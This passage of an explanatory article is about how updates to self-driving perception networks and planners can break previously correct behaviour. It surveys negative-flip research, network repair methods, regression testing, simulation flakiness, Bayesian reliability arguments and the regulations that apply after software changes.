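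To judge whether a flip rate is high, Yan and colleagues compare it with the rate they would expect if the two networks' errors were unrelated:

relative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

For update B, this is 0.6% / (98% × 1.5%), or about 41%.

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. If only the first network was right on half of those images, replacing it with the second would cause new errors on 5.2% of all the images without improving overall accuracy. They then tried several kinds of update, mostly with smaller networks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

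| What changed | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips | Relative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 30.24% → 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 30% |
| Larger network | 30.24% → 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% | 27% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.58% → 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% | 24% |
| Twice as many classes | 19.30% → 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% | 42% |

Doubling the training images, the change closest to what a carmaker does between releases, corrected errors on about nine images for every four that the network newly got wrong. Starting from the old network's weights instead of random ones did not prevent these new errors, called flips. Keeping an image in the training set did not protect it either. In one experiment, the flip rate was higher on the training images than on the test images.

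Yan and colleagues found that flips, where an update turns a correct answer into a wrong one, were more common on images about which an ensemble of networks was uncertain. But uncertainty did not clearly separate those images from the rest, so a developer who rechecked only the uncertain ones would miss some flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* reports the same problem with resistance to attack. Newer image classifiers were more robust on average but still misclassified some manipulated images that their predecessors had classified correctly.

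These research classifiers sort single photographs and make far more errors than a usable car could. A more accurate system will have fewer negative flips, since the negative flip rate can't exceed the new error rate. The relative rate may carry over better to cars. If it were between 24% and 42% for the million frames above, the update would break roughly 3,500 to 6,200 of them. This is a rough guide at best, because a commercial system trains on far more data and can use tracking to bridge a brief error. The results partly support Elluswamy's expectation that a large network trained on everything will improve everywhere. A larger network and more data both lowered the number of flips, but neither came close to removing them.

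### Training the new network to keep the old answers

A developer can reduce flips by using the old network as a teacher. In ordinary distillation, the new network learns to match all of the old one's outputs, including its mistakes. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation gives more weight to the images that the old network classified correctly:

loss for one image = usual loss + w × ½ × (distance between the new and old raw scores)²

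In the main experiment, w was 6 if the old network had been right and 1 if it had been wrong. The experiment used two networks of the same design with different random starts.

| Training of the new network | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| More weight on images the old network got right, no teacher | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
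| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Two ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

The flip rate depends on how the images are weighted. When the researchers raised the weight w to 21 for images the old network had got right, the flip rate rose to 6.94%, higher than with no measures to reduce flips. When they ignored the old network's outputs on images it had got wrong, the rate fell only to 5.25%. They suggest that the new network has to be trained on the old one's outputs for all images to reproduce its behaviour on those it got right.

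Focal distillation also reduces the number of old errors that an update fixes. In the update to a larger network, it cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the share of repaired images also fell, from 9.28% to 6.63%, and the error rate ended at 26.53% instead of 25.85%. Per hundred images, the method prevented about two new errors but left nearly three old ones that the update would otherwise have fixed. This is worthwhile only if a new error does more harm than an old one, which may be true in a car if engineers have built safeguards around the failures they know about.

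The ensembles avoid this trade-off. Each averages the raw scores of 16 networks, which cancels many of the errors peculiar to one training run. As Yan and colleagues added networks, accuracy soon stopped improving but flips kept declining. However, an ensemble of 16 needs about 16 times the computing power of a single network, which is a lot for a car that has to process images from several cameras in real time.

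Adding classes causes the most flips, and Ricci and colleagues designed a method for that case. They look at the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a network scores an image of a pedestrian 4 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist, a margin of 3. If the developer adds a kangaroo class and the same image scores 3.5 for kangaroo, the margin shrinks to 0.5, and a slight change in the image could change the network's answer to kangaroo.

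The method adds a constant, say 2, to the scores of all new classes during training. A pedestrian image then counts as correct only if its pedestrian score exceeds its original kangaroo score by more than 2. This gap remains when the developer removes the constant after training. On its own, adding the constant makes the network worse at recognising kangaroos, so the method also uses two teacher networks, the old network for the old classes and a separately trained new network for the new ones.

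On ImageNet, 9.15% of the images of old classes flipped when no special measures were taken, and the best version of focal distillation lowered that only to 7.55%. The margin method lowered it to about 6.0%, with almost the same overall error rate as ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a set of very small images, flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26%. Carmakers add classes less often than they add scenes, so the result matters mainly when a developer gives kangaroos or crossing guards their own class.

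### Changing as little as possible

In another approach, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) looks for the smallest change to one layer of a network that corrects its known errors on a list of images.

The effect of changing a weight on a network's output is often hard to calculate. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and otherwise output zero, so a new weight can alter both the value a unit passes on and whether the unit is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. One stays unchanged and determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the repair changes only this copy. If the repair changes only one layer, the output changes in direct proportion to the change in that layer's weights.

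Their worked example is a tiny network with one input and one output. It gives −0.5 for an input of 0.5, where the answer should lie between −1 and −0.8, and −1 for an input of 1.5, where it should lie between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are changes to three weights, the new outputs are

output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

A linear program is a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy such conditions while minimizing a total, here |a| + |b| + |c|. The solution is a = 0.6, b = 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. The change of 0.6 corrects the first input, but by itself it would have moved the second output from −1 to −1.9, further from its target. The change of 1.13 corrects this, and the program includes it only because the second input was on the list. For a classifier, the conditions require the correct class to have the highest raw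 score.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on an image classifier with nine classes. The classifier was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 difficult ones. They measured drawdown, the accuracy the classifier lost on ordinary photographs because of the repair.

| Method | Correct on the 752 photographs | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, two settings | 100% | 13.4 and 15.4 points |
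| Minimal repair, best layer | 100% | 5.3 points |
| Gentler fine-tuning, two settings | 18.2% and 19.4% | None (a gain of 0.4 points) |

The gentler version changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped once accuracy fell on the quarter of the images held back for checking. It did no harm but repaired almost nothing.

The minimal repair's advantage is somewhat overstated because the researchers reported the layer with the lowest drawdown on the test photographs. There were only about 500 of these, so 5.3 points is about 26 photographs. Drawdown is a net figure, so the number of negative flips may be higher. A carmaker that adds 752 difficult scenes to millions of old ones should see much less drawdown than a developer who fine-tunes mainly on the difficult scenes.

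Fine-tuning did better in a test with fog. A network that read handwritten digits was right on 96.5% of clear images and 19.5% of foggy ones. Minimal repair of its second layer, using 100 digits at every density of fog up to a maximum, raised accuracy in fog by 42.9 points and lowered it on clear images by 2.4. With one choice of settings, fine-tuning gained 60.0 points in fog and lost 3.2 on clear images, but with another it gained 37.7 and lost 31.4. Fine-tuning can therefore work well, as long as the developer tries several settings and measures the losses.

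Fu and Li leave the original weights alone and add a small patch network, in a method called REASSURE:

repaired output = original output + patch

A network built from on-off units divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its output follows a linear formula. The patch acts fully in the region that contains the faulty input and fades to zero just outside it. Fu and Li prove that outputs stay exactly the same in regions that don't touch the repaired one, and that neighbouring regions that met the specification before the patch still meet it.

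A repair this precise may cover very few images. The next camera frame of the same billboard could well fall in a different region and need its own patch. For large images, calculating the regions also takes too much computation, so Fu and Li attached the patches to a late layer of the network. This lets a patch cover images with similar features, but no longer guarantees that it affects only nearby images. They compared this version with other methods on a ten-class network that started at 83.1% accuracy.

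| Images to repair | REASSURE | Retraining with the original data | Minimal repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 81.3% | 82.1% (fixed 96% of the images) | 68.9% | 66.9% |

*Accuracy on ordinary photographs after the repair*

Retraining with the original data, the method closest to commercial practice, kept accuracy about as high as the patches did but changed the outputs much more. After the repair of 50 images, the largest change in any class's output averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 for REASSURE. A planner that uses those outputs as well as the top label would receive very different values from the retrained network, even though its accuracy had hardly changed.

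### Sixteen repair methods compared

Researchers usually test their own repair methods on networks they chose themselves. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on the same five image classifiers, which ranged from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet. The study used the negative flip rate to measure backward compatibility, or how well a repaired network preserves earlier correct answers.

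| What the method changes | Errors fixed, on average | Negative flip rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by retraining or fine-tuning | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

The first column is a share of the network's errors and the second is a share of all test images, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Methods that fixed more errors generally broke more correct answers. In a test on small photographs, Editable Training fixed 36% of the errors but broke correct answers on about 12% of all the images, and accuracy went from 65.54% to 65.48%. A method that makes small random mutations broke almost no correct answers, but it also fixed almost no errors.

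Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used methods that change the whole network. The low flip rate for methods that change only selected layers also comes from an easier set of networks, because neither of the two methods in that group worked on the ImageNet network. You et al. could apply one of them, REASSURE, to only two of the five networks.

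Repair became harder as networks grew. The Apricot method fixed over 70% of the errors in the digit network but only 2.6% in an 18-layer network for small photographs, and it ruined the ImageNet network. Fine-tuning or retraining on selected or altered images still worked at that size, with flip rates from 0.18% to 3.51%. Those methods most closely resemble a carmaker's data loop, but their flip rates vary too widely to predict what a particular update would do.

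You et al. also tried running the original and repaired networks together and combining their answers, for example by averaging their confidence. In the case they describe in detail, this reduced flips while accuracy stayed relatively high. The proposed repair for flashing emergency lights keeps the original detector running for a similar reason. Running a second network requires more computing power.

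A repair can be much safer when the fault has a definite cause. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults that occur when engineers move a vision network to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to find and undo each fault by editing the weights. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 sound ones alone. No edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points, while fine-tuning often did harm. The agent repaired the network in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. Unfamiliar scenes are harder because there is no earlier, correct set of weights to restore.

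### A series of updates to a driving planner

Carmakers update their software repeatedly, so losses could build up. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this with planners, which receive the positions of surrounding objects and choose a path. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, uses no camera images, so it doesn't measure regressions in perception.

The researchers treated a planner as the version in service and fine-tuned it on seven groups of recorded driving, one after another, with 413,939 examples in all. The groups had labels such as following a lead vehicle, waiting for pedestrians and standing still. The updated planner then drove through 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. It passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the drivable road, drove in the right direction and made enough progress.

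They compared four ways to update two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Adapter training changes only small added layers, which are less than 2% of the planner's size. With replay, the adapters also train on 512 stored examples from each earlier group. With projection, the training program removes the part of each adjustment that would most affect earlier groups. The table gives the results for one order of the groups.

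| Update method | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

*Scenarios that the planner passed before the updates and failed afterwards / the reverse. Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 of 56 and Diffusion Planner 48.*

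Some of these changes are due to chance. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, so PlanTF's result with replay may be little more than noise. Diffusion Planner lost 28 scenarios with plain adapters, which is too many to be explained by chance.

Most of that damage came from one group, the scenes labelled as stationary. When this group came last, replay removed almost 99% of the harm that training on it did to the other groups. When it came first, replay had no stored examples yet and gave no protection, although later updates undid much of the damage. Replay mainly protected the kinds of scenes it replayed. On fast driving, which none of the seven groups covered, the Diffusion Planner's average position error rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres even with replay. More than half of that rise appeared after the first update, and a change in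 how the researchers handled the weights at that point may have contributed.

In 24 runs with different seeds and orders, no update method measurably improved on the original planner in closed-loop simulation on 56 scenarios. A test that small could have missed a modest gain, so Li and colleagues tested the eight main runs on 630 scenarios, and every updated planner scored below the original. Later runs with another kind of adapter produced a few scores slightly above the original, but within the margin of error.

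Forgetting explains only part of this. Just after PlanTF had trained on each group, its driving score on that group was already 0.130 below the original planner's, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over its 12 runs. Later updates lowered the score by only about another 0.007. A developer who measured forgetting from the end of each training stage would have found almost none and missed that the planner had become worse than the one in service.

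Training on all seven groups at once is closer to how a carmaker retrains, and it recovered much of the lost performance. With full fine-tuning, PlanTF scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 after separate updates and 0.528 originally. With adapters, Diffusion Planner scored 0.822, compared with 0.318 after separate updates and 0.823 originally.

The losses from separate updates are therefore weak evidence about Tesla or Waymo, which train on far more data and can mix old scenes with new ones. The joint runs are more relevant, but these planners have only about two million and six million weights, and the researchers had trained the original PlanTF themselves. A larger system might gain from the same kind of update. Its developer would still have to compare the updated version with the one in service, scenario by scenario, because lower error on the new training data did not make these planners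 drive better.

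## Can tests show that a fix has broken nothing?

To compare an updated network with the one in service, a developer needs scenes to run both on and a way to decide when it has tested enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees had no universal threshold for enough testing, but weighed requirements, measurements and engineering experience. Two said time and money also limited how much they tested. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the companies may not be typical.

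### One fix on its way to release

Suppose a car has braked for a stop sign printed on a billboard, and engineers have retrained the network to ignore such pictures. They store the recording with the correct result, "no stop sign applies here", and test every later version of the network on it. A collection of stored tests like this is called a regression suite. In the testing process that Song and colleagues derived from their interviews, failures and unfamiliar situations from the road are continually added to the suite.

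The recording is a weak test if the engineers also trained on it, because the network may have memorised it. They need pictures of other billboards that they kept out of the training data. They also need scenes in which the fix could do harm, such as a real stop sign in front of a billboard or in a road worker's hand.

Next, engineers run the old and new networks on a large set of labelled frames and list every frame on which the answers differ. This list can reveal new failures that barely change the overall error rate. For example, suppose 2,000 of a million frames show a hand-held stop sign, and the error rate on those frames rises from 5% with the old network to 15% with the new one. The new network makes 200 more errors on them, which adds only 0.02 percentage points to its overall error rate.

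Comparing the old and new versions on each subgroup of scenes, such as night, rain or hand-held signs, shows where the fix has made the system worse, but it also produces false alarms. If the fix changed nothing in 200 subgroups, a statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged ones would still flag about ten as worse. Engineers then have to retest the flagged subgroups on fresh recordings.

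Replaying whole recorded drives is an open-loop test, which shows what the new software would have done at each moment. In a closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change what happens next. The two kinds of test can give conflicting results, as they did for the planners in the ContinualDrive experiments.

Engineers develop the network on large computers, then convert and compress it to run on the car's smaller one. They may have run the earlier tests only on the original version. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees reported that a network may behave differently after conversion, so the team has to repeat tests on the converted version, first with the car's computer connected to a simulator and then in a complete vehicle.

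On a closed track, the team can put up a real billboard and drive past it repeatedly. On public roads, the new version either drives under a trained driver's supervision or runs in shadow mode. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as Waymo's three basic types of testing.

Finally, the developer installs the update in part of the fleet. Suppose the fleet gives 500,000 rides a week and 1% of the cars get the update, so the updated cars give 5,000 rides in the first week. A new fault that occurs once in 1,000 rides has a 99% chance of appearing in that week. One that occurs once in 100,000 rides has only a 5% chance, yet it would cause about five failures a week across the whole fleet. If a fault does appear, the developer can roll back to the previous version, but the cars will then brake for billboards again.

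### How Waymo and others approve a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of its release decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a particular version of the software and hardware for particular places and a particular fleet size. The criteria include cybersecurity, traffic rules and the handling of individual bugs.

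One criterion is the predicted collision rate. Waymo estimates this rate by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how those events could have turned out. It then compares the rate with one for human drivers and checks whether the new release is worse than earlier ones. Another criterion sets target rates for improper stops and stranded cars, which caused much of the trouble in the San Francisco power cut later that year.

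Another criterion covers conflicts that other road users cause, such as a car that pulls out in front. Waymo compares its software with a reference, for example a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Each scenario counts for or against the software, and Waymo sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios. A release could therefore meet this criterion despite newly failing some scenarios, if it does better on others in the same group. Waymo might still catch those failures, because it also reviews individual bugs and risks. Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked whole deployments.

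Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to release the software. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result. The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, phase the update in across the fleet, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from faults the tests missed. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the last step, in which Waymo monitors whether the cars on the road meet the measures it used to approve the release.

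Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how large a regression would stop a release. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

Tesla's website describes open-loop and closed-loop tests and large suites of test cases made from fleet recordings, but the company has not published a comparable list of release criteria. In most of its cars the owner has to supervise the system, so customers in effect do part of the supervised testing. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW describes the framework it used to release a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The numbers in the published examples are illustrative and not always realistic.

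### Tests that need no correct answer

A fleet records far more driving than people can label, and without a label a test program can't directly check whether the network's output is correct. Metamorphic testing instead runs the software on two or more related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs, as *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) explains. For example, if the network detects a stop sign in an image, it should still detect the sign after a little drizzle is added. If it doesn't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, so the test has found an error without needing a label.

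An early experiment with lidar showed how much this can reveal. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) credits Zhou and Sun with using the method to find potentially fatal errors in lidar perception. They tested Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses a map to pick out the drivable area and discards lidar points outside it before it looks for obstacles. Extra points outside that area should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear:

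obstacles found in the original frame ⊆ obstacles found after adding points

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. For each of three experiments, Zhou and Sun took 1,000 recorded frames, scattered random points outside the drivable area, and counted the obstacles before and after.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles than before |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
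| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1%. In one frame, adding ten stray points made the software miss a pedestrian. The counts may understate the problem, because a missed obstacle goes unnoticed if the software also reports one that isn't there. But the experiments left out Apollo's tracking software, which might have compensated when an obstacle was briefly lost.

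Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018, eight days before the Uber crash in Tempe. Baidu's team confirmed it on 19 March and suggested fine-tuning the models on altered data. The fine-tuned models would then need to be checked for regressions.

The engineers with the billboard problem can use the same idea on unlabelled recordings. They might run the old and new versions on each scene and on a copy with a billboard added at the roadside. The billboard should not change how the car responds to a real stop sign. If it does so more often with the new version than with the old one, the fix has probably done harm.

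However, a network that misses the sign in both images would pass, because its answers agree. The engineers also have to be sure that the change should not affect the answer. In one test of a simulated drone, researchers rotated every object in the scene but not the sun. A shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The shadow meant that the two scenes were not equivalent, although the test did uncover a real weakness in the drone's vision.

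### Where simulated and stored tests mislead

Simulation lets engineers test a car against many different sunsets in one night, but simulated images differ from what a camera records. People interviewed by Song and colleagues said the differences included materials, reflections and sensor behaviour, and that lighting and shadows were costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully. A simulator may therefore be good enough to test how a car plans its path but not whether it sees a white trailer against a bright sky.

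A network may fail a simulated test because of an artefact that no real camera would produce, or pass because the simulated glare is simpler than real glare. Newer techniques create more realistic scenes by rebuilding them from real recordings, but the interviewees said that reflections and physical materials are still hard to reproduce this way. Developers can measure part of the difference between simulated and real scenes by rebuilding a recorded scene in the simulator and comparing the network's output on the two versions.

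In a simulator, a test can also pass on one run and fail on another with the same software. Engineers call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces this to physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, were potentially flaky.

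Even a small share of flaky scenarios can hide a regression. Suppose a suite has 2,000 scenarios, and 60 of them (3%) are flaky and fail half the time. If engineers run the same software twice, about 15 scenarios will pass the first time and fail the second. If an update broke five scenarios, the engineers would see about 20 such changes and would not know which five the update caused.

Testers can run each scenario many times and compare how often it fails before and after the fix. They can also use more than one simulator, since results on which two simulators agree are likely to be more reliable, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). Discarding flaky tests is simpler, but some may be flaky because the car only just copes with the scene, and a slight loss of ability would matter there.

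Real cars have a similar problem. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce, and none of the interviewees had a general solution. If a failure occurs in one run out of 50, a car has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without failing, even if nothing has been fixed. Engineers would need about 150 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that it now occurs in fewer than one run in 50.

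A suite built from past failures can also show only that old problems have not returned, because it contains no examples of kinds of failure that nobody has met. The suite becomes less informative as engineers repeatedly adjust the network to pass it. Developers add generated scenes and new combinations of familiar things, but Song and colleagues found no established method for deciding when a collection is complete or realistic enough. Waymo's criteria include one partial check, the rate at which the company discovers new situations that could cause serious injury. If that rate stays high, the suite is probably still missing many others.

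### What a clean result proves

If a network fails on a share p of scenes, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 tests on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is about 5%. A developer who sees none in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of tests.

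That is reassuring only if the scene is rare. If a fleet gives half a million rides a week and meets one such scene on each ride, it meets half a million of them a week.

| Clean tests | Failure rate ruled out | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 20 weeks |

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent the scenes the cars will meet. Three thousand frames from 100 drives past billboards are closer to 100 independent tests, which would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that some assessments don't need to assume independence. The second assumption is a particular problem for regression suites because engineers choose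 the scenes that caused trouble, so passing every test doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

Driving on public roads provides a more representative sample, but the most serious events are extremely rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same formula to road deaths. US traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would need

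3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Crashes with minor injuries are much more common than fatal ones, so a developer can measure their rate sooner.

### Does an update reset the count?

A fleet that drives five million miles a week would cover 275 million miles in just over a year, but its software would probably change many times in that period. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that the usual statistical methods assume a constant failure rate, so the count of miles must restart from zero after each update.

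Discarding millions of miles of driving because of one small change seems wasteful, but counting them in full ignores the possibility that the change caused a regression. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that in current practice the choice is often all or nothing. Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London, have developed a method between these extremes, called conservative Bayesian inference.

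A Bayesian assessment starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior. The conservative method needs only a few statements that they can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000", and calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits those statements.

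*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is too optimistic to use an assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one example, the assessor's expected failure rate for the old system is about 1 in 1,000, and the new system then passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000 for the new system, but the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs gives 1 in 38,000. The results differ because the update may have turned a bad system into a mediocre one, which tests are less likely to expose.

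Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues calculated how much a long, failure-free record with the old version can contribute. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe, however safe the old one was. If the new version has passed n tests, the lowest justified confidence that its failure rate is at most r approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

as the old record grows. Here ε is a stricter failure rate, which the assessor already believes, with some confidence, that both versions meet. In the table, r is 1 in 1,000, ε is 1 in 10,000, φ is 95%, and the assessor is 80% sure at the start that the new version meets the stricter rate.

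| Tests passed by the new version | Confidence without the old record | Confidence with a very long old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| 3,000 | 98.4% | 99.6% |

The old record helps most at the beginning, when a developer must decide whether to release the update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, reached the same conclusion for a related case. But as the first row shows, before the new version has passed any tests, even an endless clean record can't raise the justified confidence above φ. How much the old record helps therefore depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did no harm.

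Confidence that an update has not reduced safety (φ) is easiest to defend if the new version can fail only where the old one did. Adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action nearly meets this condition, as long as unnecessary braking doesn't count as a failure. Retraining a network doesn't, because it can cause negative flips, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right. The developer could instead cite its record of past updates. But to support a φ of 95% from that record alone, at a 95% confidence level, it would need about 59 comparable updates in a row that had not reduced safety, and a reliable way of knowing that they hadn't. Otherwise, the developer must still rely on regression tests, despite their limits.

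Confidence in the new system also depends on exactly what is assumed about the improvement. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies weaker assumptions. In one example, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues reproduce, confidence in the new system rises with the old system's clean record until about 500 million uses and then falls. If we have, say, 90% overall confidence that the new system is no worse, the remaining 10% chance that it is worse may lie entirely in the case where the old system was extremely safe. An extremely long clean record makes that case more likely, which lowers confidence in the new system.

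Old tests can count for much less than new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues worked through an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The researchers leave software updates to future work. Old tests could easily count for even less after an update, because a developer can't count negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) in advance, the way they can count rainy days.

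Real fleets have some failures, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that contain a few. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another extension, which links staged rollout to the statistics. The developer calculates a lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure for a set period, and allows more driving as failure-free driving raises that bound.

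Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to assessments that reduce a car's safety to a single probability of an accident per mile. This probability doesn't distinguish miles on an empty suburban street from miles through a motorway closure at night. It could stay the same after an update that made the car safer on the street and less safe at the closure. A developer who counts miles driven before an update as evidence of the updated car's safety therefore also has to know the conditions in which they were driven.

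### What standards and regulators require after a change

Several standards call for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the safety case as a "living document" that the developer reviews and reissues after each design change. The paper also notes that leaving a system unchanged may be riskier than updating it, for instance after a critical flaw is found.

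| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main duty after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary international standard, published in 2022 | Reassess hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a misread sign, and watch for new ones in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary provisional specification, published in 2024 | Renew the safety evidence for a retrained model and its data |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary US standard, first published in 2020 | Work out which safety arguments the change affects and revise them |
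| UN Regulation 156 | In force since 2021 where countries apply it | Assess and record how each software update affects approved systems |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026, likely to take effect in early 2027 | Keep the safety case valid and monitor and report on cars in service |

None of these sets a maximum negative flip rate or a number of miles to drive after an update. Under ISO 21448, developers define acceptance criteria and validation targets but choose the values themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that UL 4600 encourages developers to use operating experience as evidence. But Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, warns that each update may invalidate that experience.

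UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing software updates. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't extend to detecting that a correctly installed network has become worse at recognising stop signs.

The UN's rules on automated driving are newer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They were adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, while a Global Technical Regulation is also meant for other countries, including the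 US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the requirements of the global rules: a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and virtual, track and road tests. The page reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Draft guidance also covers how a manufacturer should show that its simulations are credible.

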